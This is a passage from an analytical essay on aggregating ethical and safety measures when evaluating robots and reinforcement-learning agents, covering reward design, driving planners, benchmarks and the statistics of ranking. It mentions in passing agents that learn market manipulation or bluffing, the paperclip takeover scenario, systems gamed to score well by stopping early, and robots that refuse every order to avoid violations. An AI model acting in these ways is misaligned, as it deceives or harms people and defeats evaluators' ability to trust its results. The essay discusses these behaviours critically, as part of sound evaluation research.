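Harsanyi's sum adds up the utilities of different people, while most robot studies add up scores on different measures. Each resident decides how much her own privacy matters compared with quick help, so researchers don't need to set one trade-off for everyone. They do need to know her preferences, and simulated residents rarely have any. The theorem also provides no way to compare one resident's utility with another's, so it leaves open how much weight each resident should get.

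Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to the evaluator. Suppose two residents are in equal pain and the robot has one dose of painkiller. If the residents' weights are equal, giving it to the first, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all produce the same total utility. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. But an evaluator who considers the two direct choices equally good and prefers the coin toss to both violates independence. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the residents care about fair treatment, in which case fairness should be counted in their utilities.

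### Impossible populations

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not maximise a single objective function. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several sets of plausible conditions on these comparisons are contradictory. One proof has four steps:

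1. Start with a population in which everyone has an excellent life, and which is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. It is plausible that there is one.
2. Make these people slightly better off and add many others whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
3. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone is equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the added people. If there are enough added people, this is at least as good.
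4. Make everyone in that population slightly better off, but keep their lives barely worth living. This is better.

The final population is better than the first, which contradicts the first step. No complete ranking can therefore meet all four conditions. A utility ranks everything, and so does a rule that puts one measure strictly before another, so neither can meet them.

Eckersley would build uncertainty into the objective. One way is to leave some comparisons open, and he proves that at least two steps in such a cycle have to stay open. Another is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one step, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and in a cycle of four steps at least one has a 25% chance or more of being violated. He admits that a machine then needs a way to act when it is unsure, such as asking a person, but researchers reporting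 results can leave the comparison open.

These theorems are weak evidence against using a utility to evaluate most care robots, because fetching a bag does not affect who will exist. Eckersley anticipates this objection and replies that computer systems that allocate doctors' time already affect how long people live and whether they have children. He also expects similar contradictions between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but this is a conjecture for most of them.

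Aliman and Kester agree that utilities over outcomes alone are a safety risk, but argue that the theorems don't apply to utilities that depend on the observer's mental state. This avoids the contradiction only if the observer's standards change during the comparison, and then she has no fixed ranking for a machine to maximise. If she ranks all the populations from one standpoint and accepts all four conditions, the contradiction remains.

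### A planner with five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines several moral principles into one penalty score. At each step, the planner estimates the risk that each of many possible paths poses to every road user. It calculates this risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, rated from 0 to 1.

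A limit on acceptable risk comes first. The car may exceed it only if it has no better option. Among the paths within the limit, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. The risk cost is

w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk to road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence. J_R is a discount for risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a driver breaking traffic rules.

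The limit on risk means that the planner isn't maximising a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million, overtaking a cyclist carries a risk of 15 in a million, and staying behind her carries a risk of 2 in a million. The car then stays behind. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the car makes the trip. Before the toss, the plan to overtake carries a risk of 7.5 in a million, which is within the limit, so the planner can choose it for being quicker, and this violates the independence axiom. The limit still seems reasonable to me, because the cyclist is at risk only if the car is on the road, and by then the coin toss no longer lowers her risk.

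Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The ethical planner weighted the principles equally, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put the car itself at about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but put other road users at much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm from simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, although the ethical and selfish planners did about equal harm to other road users as a whole. There were few accidents, so the risk figures are probably more informative than the harm figures.

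These results show that counting everyone's risk helps. They don't show that the equality and worst-harm terms help, because the study had no planner that minimised only the average risk. The researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't respond to the car.

The equality term can make the car choose a path that is worse for one person and no better for anyone else. Suppose two people each face a risk of 0.02, and a small change of course would reduce one person's risk to 0.01 without affecting the other's. The change lowers the average risk from 0.02 to 0.015 but raises the difference from 0 to 0.01. With equal weights, the sum of the two terms rises from 0.02 to 0.025, so the car stays on the more dangerous course if everything else is equal. The same thing happens with any number of people when the car could protect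 whoever is already safest, provided w_E is more than half of w_B. A utility of Harsanyi's kind with positive weights would never rank the more dangerous course higher.

Because J_B is an average, a given risk to one pedestrian adds a tenth as much to it when there are 20 road users as when there are two. The terms for travel time and comfort don't depend on how many people are around, so protecting the pedestrian can count for less against a quicker journey when the street is crowded.

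A more serious problem is that the responsibility discount can give the car a reason to put a responsible person at greater risk, which it should never do. The formula in the 2022 preprint divides J_B by the number of road users but doesn't divide J_R. With ten road users and a responsibility of 0.2, raising one person's risk by 0.01 adds 0.001 to J_B and 0.002 to J_R, so the two terms together favour the higher risk. This may be a slip in the printed formula, and dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix it.

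*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics accused the planner of taking ethical principles out of context and combining principles that can conflict. The potential for conflict is not a decisive objection, because the weights are meant to resolve it. The objection about context has some force, because the worst-harm term is based on John Rawls's theory of justice, which concerns the basic institutions of a society rather than individual driving decisions.

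Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view and ignores differences in how well road users can predict each other and in how badly a collision would hurt them. They are right that the planner ignores what a cyclist can't see coming, but its harm model does account for mass and for whether a person has a vehicle around them. In a collision between a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, it assigns about 94% of the change in speed to the cyclist.

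Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, the risk as other road users would see it, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average instead of the car's risk alone reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. These are percentages of different amounts, so one can't subtract them. The researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car, and those road users didn't react to it.

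The version that considered only other road users' risk had the highest average risk of the three because it put the car itself in so much danger. Tolksdorf and colleagues could identify this cause because they recorded the car's risk and other road users' risk separately in every run.

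## The dispute over scalar rewards and what it implies for evaluation

The driving planners above choose their paths with formulas their designers wrote. Other robots learn by trial and error, so the choice between one number and several arises during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. It uses these rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible.

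In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. They reject the view that each ability needs its own signal or objective. In one of their examples, an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

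The reward in this hypothesis is a scalar, meaning a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a scalar can produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that an intelligent agent generally needs a list of rewards, with one entry for each objective. Silver and colleagues had called the single reward the general case and multiple objectives a special one. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the list is the general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They are right that a method for lists also works for single numbers. But an agent that learns from a list still has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a way to settle conflicts between the entries.

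### What one reward can express

Vamplew and colleagues object first that a scalar can't express everything people want. Whatever the weights, a weighted sum never selects some compromises, such as the middle policy in the care-home example. They add that no scalar can represent lexical priority. This is true when the options vary continuously, but anyone can number a finite list of options in order of preference, whatever the reasons for the order.

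Another limit arises when the reward depends only on where the robot is and what it does there. Suppose a robot passes two bedrooms on its round and should knock at exactly one of them, no matter which. Knocking at the first door earns *a* points, knocking at the second earns *b*, and passing a door without knocking earns nothing. Knocking at either door alone must earn more than knocking at neither, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. But then knocking at both earns *a* + *b*, which is more than either alone, so no choice of *a* and *b* produces the right behaviour.

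The problem disappears if the robot keeps track of whether it has already knocked, because the first knock can then earn one point and the second can lose two. A single reward can therefore express this task, but only if the robot's description of its situation includes the relevant part of its past.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, apply this idea to an ethical limit. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which cows, bats and snails are easy food, and counted killing one of them as a violation. One of their designs maximises

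utility = gate × game score − number of killings

where the gate is close to 1 while the agent has killed at most one creature in the episode and close to 0 after that. With a game score of 35, an episode with one killing is worth about 34 points and an episode with two is worth about −2. No weighted sum of score and killings behaves like this, because a weighted sum charges the same price for every killing.

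After each step, the agent receives the change in this utility as its reward, and it can see its running totals for game score and violations. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode. Singh and colleagues mostly discounted later rewards slightly, which makes the method approximate. The method partly supports both sides of the dispute. A scalar reward can express much more than a weighted sum, but the program has to keep a separate total for each objective to compute it.

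### Preferences that change after training

The second objection is that people may not know their preferences until after the robot is trained, or may change them. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a self-driving car whose passenger has a bad back and is in no hurry. The passenger assigns weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. At a speed bump, the car can brake or accelerate.

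| Option | Speed | Saving | Comfort | Total for this passenger | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 | 2.24 |

The last column adds a second passenger, who is late for a train. A car that has received only the first passenger's totals can't calculate what the second would prefer, so it needs retraining. A car that has received all three numbers can learn several policies in advance and switch between them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) mentions an agent that watches a person's reactions. When the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and picks another policy.

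Defenders of a single reward can reply that the weights may be treated as part of the car's situation, like its position. Deschamps and colleagues describe methods that do this by training one neural network on many randomly chosen weights. Each choice then maximises one total, but the network can adapt to a new passenger. This works only if the designers kept speed, saving and comfort separate when they set up the training, so Vamplew and colleagues are still right on the practical point.

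### The risk of unsafe behaviour

Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single reward dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to the superintelligent machine in a thought experiment, which enslaves humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. A less dramatic example is a program that trades a household's solar power. If its only reward is the money it saves, it may learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market.

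A list of rewards doesn't prevent this by itself. The trading program would bluff just as readily with separate rewards for cost and comfort, because neither covers honesty. Designers have to think of a harm before they can add it to the list, and once they have, they can also subtract a penalty for it from a single reward.

The better argument for a list is that it could help a system recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. In another example from Vamplew and colleagues, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system with separate objectives for human safety, animal safety, product damage and production could detect that it has never had to trade these off against one another, then call a person or shut down. If something went wrong, people could also check which objective it had sacrificed. This is plausible, but they report no experiment in which agents trained on lists did less harm.

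### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* that a single reward can also give ethics priority over the task in every problem of a certain kind. They illustrate the proof with a small simulation called the public civility game, in which an agent on its way to a goal finds rubbish blocking its path. The agent can throw the rubbish aside and risk hitting another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer.

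The agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step before that. It also loses 10 points for throwing rubbish at the other agent and gains 10 for putting it in the bin. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.7, so the 10 points for using the bin, which come after four steps, are worth about 2.4 at the start. The three rewards combine into

total = task + w × (penalty + praise)

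where w is the ethical weight. The table shows the three policies that come first at some weight, with their totals at three values of w.

| Policy | Task | Penalty | Praise | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | **3.67** | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Hits nobody but doesn't aim for the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
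| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | **2.99** |

The first policy scores highest up to a weight of 0.24, the second from 0.24 to 0.7, and the third above 0.7. The researchers set the weight to 0.71, and a standard learning method then learned to use the bin.

The proof works by eliminating policies. The second policy is 1.68 points ahead of the third on the task and 2.4 behind on ethics, so its total is lower once the weight on ethics exceeds 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. Every other policy that falls short ethically also has such a threshold. A finite problem has a limited number of policies to check, so there is a highest threshold, and above it only ethical policies can come first. Policies that choose at random don't change this, because a random mixture never has a higher average total than the best policy in it.

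This is the best technical case that a single number can express an ethical priority. It is consistent with the earlier argument about the manager who accepts no added risk of death, because he ranks gambles with every possible probability of death, however small, while a finite problem has only a limited number of policies to compare.

The restriction matters for robots that can vary their actions continuously. Suppose a robot can move at any speed *s* above a harmless crawl, and gains *s* points for the task while causing *s*² points of expected harm. If harm has weight *w*, the robot maximises *s* − *ws*², so it chooses *s* = 1 / (2*w*), which is 0.05 at a weight of 10 and 0.0005 at a weight of 1,000. Raising the weight reduces the expected harm, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

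### What the designers have to know

Finding the right weight takes a lot of information. First, someone has to express the norms and praiseworthy actions as rewards. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a penalty should be −10 and not −50, and report that published penalties for collisions by self-driving cars range from −10 to −1,000. In the civility game, the calculated weight compensates for the choice of scale. A later version, in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), uses ethical rewards of 1 instead of 10, and the required weight rises from 0.7 to 7.

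The 2022 article gives 7.1 as a suitable weight but later prints it as 0.71, which is probably left over from the first version. With ethical rewards of 1, a weight of 0.71 would make throwing rubbish at the other agent the best policy.

Rigley and colleagues suggest replacing hand-set rewards with mathematical models that experts already use. For a drone that delivers emergency aid, they multiply together a model's predictions of deaths, people affected and damage costs. This makes the rewards less arbitrary but still requires judgement, because the researchers assumed that the three predictions matter equally and set the reward for reaching the destination by hand, at 50.

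Second, it must be possible to break no norms and earn the most praise at the same time. If the robot nanny earns praise for every rescue, this condition fails and the proof doesn't apply, because pushing the child back into the lake allows another rescue but breaks a norm. The 2022 article explicitly sets aside moral dilemmas, yet these are often the cases where people most want to know what a robot will do.

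Third, the designers need a model of how each action changes the environment, and they have to consider every state in which the robot might start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulated agent that has an assigned task, must avoid pushing people and should rescue them. The required weight was 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, but 3.56 when the calculation covered every state. A weight of 1 would therefore be enough in the standard test but too low for a robot in an unexpected state. The reported training weight was 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover that agent.

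This test is useful because the civility game has had little outside scrutiny. In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues found four papers that used it, all by the same team.

Finally, the proof concerns the best possible policy, so a learning method that finds only a fairly good one may still produce an agent that throws rubbish at people.

### Judging robots that fall short

That last condition limits what the result implies for evaluation. Designers can choose any weight above the threshold because they care only about which policy ranks first. Evaluators usually have to compare robots that are all imperfect, so the exact weight matters to them.

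Suppose robot X puts the rubbish in the bin in nine episodes out of ten and throws it at the other agent in the tenth. Robot Y never hits anyone and never uses the bin. With the values in the table, X averages 1.00 for the task, −1 for penalties and 2.16 for praise, so its total is 1.00 + 1.16w, where w is the weight on penalties and praise. Y's total is 2.27 for any value of w.

| Ethical weight | Robot X | Robot Y | Higher total |
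|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.82 | 2.27 | Y |
| 2 | 3.32 | 2.27 | X |

Both weights are high enough to make using the bin the best policy, but they rank these two robots in opposite orders. The higher ethical weight favours the robot that throws rubbish at people, because the praise for using the bin outweighs the penalty for hitting someone. A weight that is good enough for training can therefore be a poor basis for judging the result.

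Unlike the learning agent, evaluators do not need to weight the penalty against the praise. They can publish the two separately and leave X and Y unranked.

Singh and colleagues did this in the Craftax study by testing every agent in a version of the game that counts each violation but gives no penalties, so the measures don't depend on how the agent learned. The table compares three of their training methods: the utility with the gate, a limit of 0.5 on the average number of killings per episode, and a weighted sum.

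| Training method | Average game score | Killings per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two agents look almost the same on average, but the first exceeded one killing less often. The difference is small in this task but much larger in a second one, where agents had to limit how much wood they cut. There, the agent with a limit on each episode exceeded it by more than one unit of wood, or the equivalent number of violations, in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. That result is less certain because one of only three training runs collapsed.

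The weighted-sum agent is a weaker comparison because its average alone shows that it behaved worse. It killed almost twice as often as the others, so the results for individual episodes aren't needed.

Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another, so evaluators should look at each episode separately. The premise is right, but it doesn't support allowing one killing per episode. Over ten episodes, an agent that killed one cow in each would never exceed the limit, while an agent that killed two cows in the first and none in the rest would exceed it once. The second agent looks worse by this measure, although it kills a fifth as many cows.

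### Training for several people

A robot that serves several people has to combine their interests as well as its own objectives. One approach in the 2024 overview by Vamplew and colleagues gives each person a separate reward. To combine the rewards, it sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight, which favours whoever is worst off.

Suppose one policy gives three residents utilities of 1, 5 and 9, and another gives them 4, 4 and 5. The first policy has the higher sum, 15 to 13. If the lowest utility gets a weight of 0.6, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.1, the first policy scores 3.0 and the second 4.1, so the robot follows the second. A resident's weight therefore depends on their rank under each policy, whereas in Harsanyi's sum it is fixed. Another formula, which multiplies the utilities and takes a root, ranks the policies the same way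 even if all of one resident's utilities are multiplied by ten.

These formulas work when each resident has one utility. It is harder to train a robot to serve several residents and also account for their disagreements about how much privacy, safety and speed matter. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing system that did both. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend their method to several learning agents in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, but that work addresses robots with different goals rather than residents with different values.

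Most multi-objective learning methods are efficient only with a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. A robot in a home with 40 residents would need 40 objectives if each resident had her own reward. Researchers who evaluate the finished robot don't face this limit, so they can list the results for all 40 residents and check whether the robot neglects any of them.

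## What one score hides and what many scores permit

Separate results for each of 40 residents let a care home see which one the robot neglects, but they also let the manufacturer choose which results to put in its brochure. A single score leaves the manufacturer less room to choose, but it doesn't show which resident is neglected.

### Task success that pays for harm

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announces a set of simulated robot tasks, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose the car gains 10 points for each trip and loses 30 for each collision. A careful car that completes four trips in an hour without a collision scores 40. A reckless car that completes eight trips in an hour and has one collision scores 50. Someone who sees only the 50 can't tell whether it came from eight trips with a collision or five trips without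 one.

Safety Gym has a reward for doing each task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two main reasons for separating them. First, nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe robot doesn't keep it safe during training.

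Their alternative is to set a limit on measured harm and let the program adjust the penalty until the robot meets it. Someone still has to make a value judgement, but people can discuss a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips more easily than a penalty of 30 points. Ray and colleagues add that a limit suits safety because, past some point, reducing measured harm further no longer makes a system usefully safer. That is plausible for scuffed furniture but not for injured residents, since preventing each additional injury is still worthwhile.

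The second reason concerns only training, but the first also applies to published results, because readers can't work out the level of safety from a total. Two of the learning methods that Ray and colleagues tested, PPO and TRPO, received no information about the cost. TRPO earned 9% more reward than PPO, and its excess over the cost limit was 13% larger. Suppose PPO's reward and excess each count as 1, and the total is the reward minus half the excess. TRPO then scores 0.53 and PPO 0.50, so TRPO has the higher total even though its robots behaved less safely.

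Later benchmarks kept the separation. *GUARD* (2023) reports reward, cost and cost per step separately, and every task in *CRAX* (2026) has a cost as well as a reward. But a separate safety cost can be a combined score too. In the Safety Gym experiments, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, such as touching a vase or running into a moving object, and the cost is still 1 if it does both.

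Averaging the cost over time also hides how long each violation lasts. Suppose that during an episode one robot brushes past ten people, touching each for one step, and another pins one person against a wall for ten steps. Their average costs are equal. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which would distinguish the two robots.

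### Finding out why a robot failed

Separate results can also help researchers find the cause of a failure. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested a driving program called TF++ in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes, each with one dangerous situation. The table compares TF++ with two earlier programs. The last three columns give the share of routes of each kind that each program drove without a fault.

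| Program | Driving score | Emergency braking | Traffic signs | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTwice | 62.4 | 36% | 54% | 50% |
| DriveAdapter | 64.2 | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| TF++ | 84.2 | 83% | 82% | 40% |

TF++ has by far the best overall score, 84.2, but is the worst of the three at giving way. Every result for giving way in the full comparison is a multiple of 10%, so there were probably about ten such routes, and the difference may come down to one of them. Still, the low result identifies a specific behaviour to investigate, which the overall score can't do. On another set of routes, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that TF++ couldn't yield to emergency vehicles approaching from behind, because it had no rear camera and its laser scanner couldn't tell an ambulance from any other vehicle.

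TF++ learns by imitating an expert program, which originally slowed down for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. A separate count of pedestrian collisions showed that when the researchers made the expert brake later, once the pedestrian was clearly visible, the programs that learned from it hit about a quarter as many pedestrians. The expert's own collision rate didn't change. The learners probably improved because they could now see what the expert was braking for.

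The components of a score can mislead too. On CARLA's long routes, a program called CarLLaVA had a driving score of 6.9 and an infraction score of 0.42, where 1 means no infractions. Another, Kyber-E2E, had a driving score of only 3.5 but a better infraction score, 0.50. CarLLaVA covered 18.1% of the route on average and Kyber-E2E only 8.5%, so CarLLaVA had more opportunities to commit infractions. If infractions came at a steady rate, CarLLaVA's infraction score fell by about 5% for each 1% of the route and Kyber-E2E's by about 8%, so CarLLaVA was probably the more careful driver despite its lower infraction score.

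A large change in safety can leave task success almost unchanged. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews robots in which a general-purpose AI model decides what to do and calls on other software to do it. It cites RT-Safe, a test of eight models on simulated city routes. In one version the simulation pauses while the model thinks, and in the other the traffic keeps moving. Collisions were 12.3 times as frequent when the traffic kept moving, but the models completed about as many tasks. The share of tasks completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, while a single score based mainly on task completion would hardly have changed.

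### When the score becomes the target

Once developers compete on a score, they have a reason to improve whichever part is easiest to improve. CARLA's old formula, for example, rewarded cars for stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues, who entered the 2024 competition, pointed out the flaw and proposed a correction.

The long routes contain about 100 test situations each. Under the old formula, a car that loses 2% of its remaining score in each situation would score 13 if it finished and 18 if it stopped halfway. Halving the loss to 1% would raise the score for finishing to 37, but the developers would have to make the car drive much better, while programming it to stop halfway would take almost no work.

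Publishing the components wouldn't have prevented this, but it makes the trick easy to notice, because a car that stops halfway has a route completion of 50%. Separate measures can also be gamed, since a robot that refuses every order never breaks a rule while carrying out an order. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends reporting refusals, safely completed tasks, serious violations and excessive refusals separately.

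Researchers can also tune a robot to the test. In one case the review describes, they used a benchmark's own success checker to develop a skill for one task. The score on that task rose from 0 to 80, but scores on two of the other four tasks did not improve. An average over all five would have risen by at least 16 points and hidden how narrow the gain was.

### Choosing which results to stress

The main danger of reporting many measures is that some will look good by luck. A significance test at the 5% level reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. If researchers compare two equally good robots on ten independent measures, the chance of at least one false finding is

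1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Half of these errors favour each robot, so a new robot that is no better than the old one has a 22% chance of at least one "significant" advantage. With 28 independent measures, the number that Pérez-Higueras and colleagues offer in their simulator, the chance of a false finding would be 76%.

Correlation between the measures lowers these figures. If all ten measures rise and fall together, they amount to one measure, and the chance of a false finding is back to 5%. Collision counts and closest distances are related, so the true figure for most studies is in between.

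The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten measures, each is tested at 0.5%, which brings the overall chance of a false finding below 5%. But a stricter test also misses more real differences. This matters most for rare harms, because a robot that injures slightly more people than another is more likely to appear equally safe.

A single total has the advantage of needing only one test. That advantage disappears if the researchers choose the weights after seeing the results, because they can then try different weights until their robot wins.

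### Weights that nobody stated

People still weigh results against each other when a paper gives no total. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) lists reward and cost separately and then names the method with the best trade-off. In one comparison of three methods, almost any weights would put the paper's own method, SafeQIL, first. The three have similar costs, but SafeQIL keeps 46% of the baseline's reward, while the other two keep 14% and 20%.

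In another comparison, the paper gives the "most efficient trade-off" to a rival method, SAC-GAIL. It earned a reward of 0.76, while SafeQIL earned −0.62 but had fewer safety violations. Neither method is better on both measures, so this verdict implies that 1.38 points of reward are worth the additional violations. The authors were not favouring their own method, but a reader who cares more about safety could reasonably reverse the verdict. The "best overall balance" in the rescue study also depends on such a judgement.

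*SB-TRPO* (2025) makes its judgement explicit. In its main table, dominated results are in grey, and the best reward is in bold only if the method's probability of being safe is at least 50%. That is a low standard if "unsafe" means hitting someone, but readers can see the threshold and object to it.

### How often one robot dominates

Researchers could avoid weights altogether by declaring a winner only when one robot dominates the other, but with many measures this seldom happens. Suppose two robots are equally good, the measures are independent and there are no ties. Each robot then has a one-in-two chance of leading on any given measure, so with n measures the chance that either robot leads on all of them is

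2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This is 12.5% for four measures and 0.2% for ten. The table shows how correlation changes these figures, assuming that the differences between the robots are normally distributed.

| Number of measures | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 100% |

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If robots that finish sooner always pass closer to people, no robot can dominate another on speed and distance.

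When robots are equally good, the comparison should produce no winner, but a single total would nearly always produce one. The rule is too strict, however, when one robot really is better. A robot with an 80% chance of leading on each independent measure has a 41% chance of leading on all of them if there are four measures, and only an 11% chance if there are ten. Researchers can soften the rule by treating very small differences, such as the one-scenario gap between the dutiful and deontic rescue agents, as ties.

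### Letting the measures vote

Another way to avoid weights is to let each measure rank the robots and then combine the rankings, as in an election. Researchers have studied this mostly with language models. HELM, a framework for evaluating them, reports measures such as accuracy and speed side by side, a precedent for reporting several results per robot. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats HELM's measures as voters. On formal logic questions, three models ranked as follows, with shorter times and shorter answers counting as better.

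| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting across the measures therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined.

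Averaging each model's ranks always gives an order, but the order of two models can depend on whether a third is included. The same can happen when scores are rescaled to the observed range. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Suppose there are at least three robots and two measures, and a rule has to turn every possible combination of rankings into one consistent ranking. The rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

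- If every measure ranks A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the robots on each measure. A weighted sum also uses the size of the differences, so it breaks the second condition as stated. But with fixed scales and weights, the order of A and B still depends only on their own scores, and a third robot can't reverse it. The theorem therefore shows the limits of ranking robots without exchange rates between the measures, and is not an argument against weighted sums.

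Gordienko and colleagues point out that real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting by an odd number of measures always works if the options fit on a line and each measure ranks one point highest, with other options ranked lower the further they are from it on either side. For robots, the line might run from the most cautious to the fastest. A comfort measure would rank the cautious end highest, a speed measure the fast end, and a third measure something in the middle, so the compromise would win.

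How often voting produces a consistent ranking depends on the measures. In comparisons of mostly three to five models, three measures of accuracy gave a consistent majority ranking every time, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 80.84% of cases. When there is no consistent ranking, the researchers recommend looking for a model that beats every other and, failing that, publishing a shortlist whose members each beat every model outside it. In a test on 80 other datasets, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 more gave a single winner and 18 gave a shortlist. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a choice of voting rules and can account for users' priorities.

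Voting has two weaknesses for judging how robots treat people. It ignores the size of a difference, so a robot that is a second faster and turns slightly more smoothly wins by two votes to one against a robot that injures fewer people. It also gives more influence to concerns that have more measures, so choosing the measures weights the concerns, but less openly than setting explicit weights would. With the list of measures from Francis and colleagues, collisions and near misses would get five votes and politeness would get none.

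### What researchers can do

Defenders of a single score can answer the objection that its weights are arbitrary by fixing the measures, weights and test conditions before the first run, ideally in a public register. The test conditions matter as much as the weights. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a system with a success rate of 47.1% on a benchmark. When other researchers counted only successes within the benchmark's step limit, the rate fell to 1.0%, because 97 of the 99 successes had taken more steps than the limit allowed.

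Advance registration can also lock in a mistake. If Schicktanz and colleagues had registered their first measure of danger, they would have committed to counting a resident as unsafe even while a nurse was beside her. Researchers who find such an error should correct it and publish the results from both measures.

Weights that suit one setting may not suit another. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. A hospital and a care home might therefore need to weight the same test results differently, which they can do only if the researchers publish the score for each metric.

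Publishing the results of every episode is better still. Readers can then apply their own weights, check whether a good average includes a few terrible runs, and see which measures are correlated. This is easy in simulation. The simulator by Pérez-Higueras and colleagues already saves its measures for each time step, and separately for each type of simulated pedestrian, so readers could check whether a robot treats frightened people worse than others.

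Researchers can also show how the ranking changes with the weights. The table does this for five learning methods from the Safety Gym paper. The total is reward − w × violations, where violations are the average excess over the cost limit. Results are again scaled so that PPO's equal 1.

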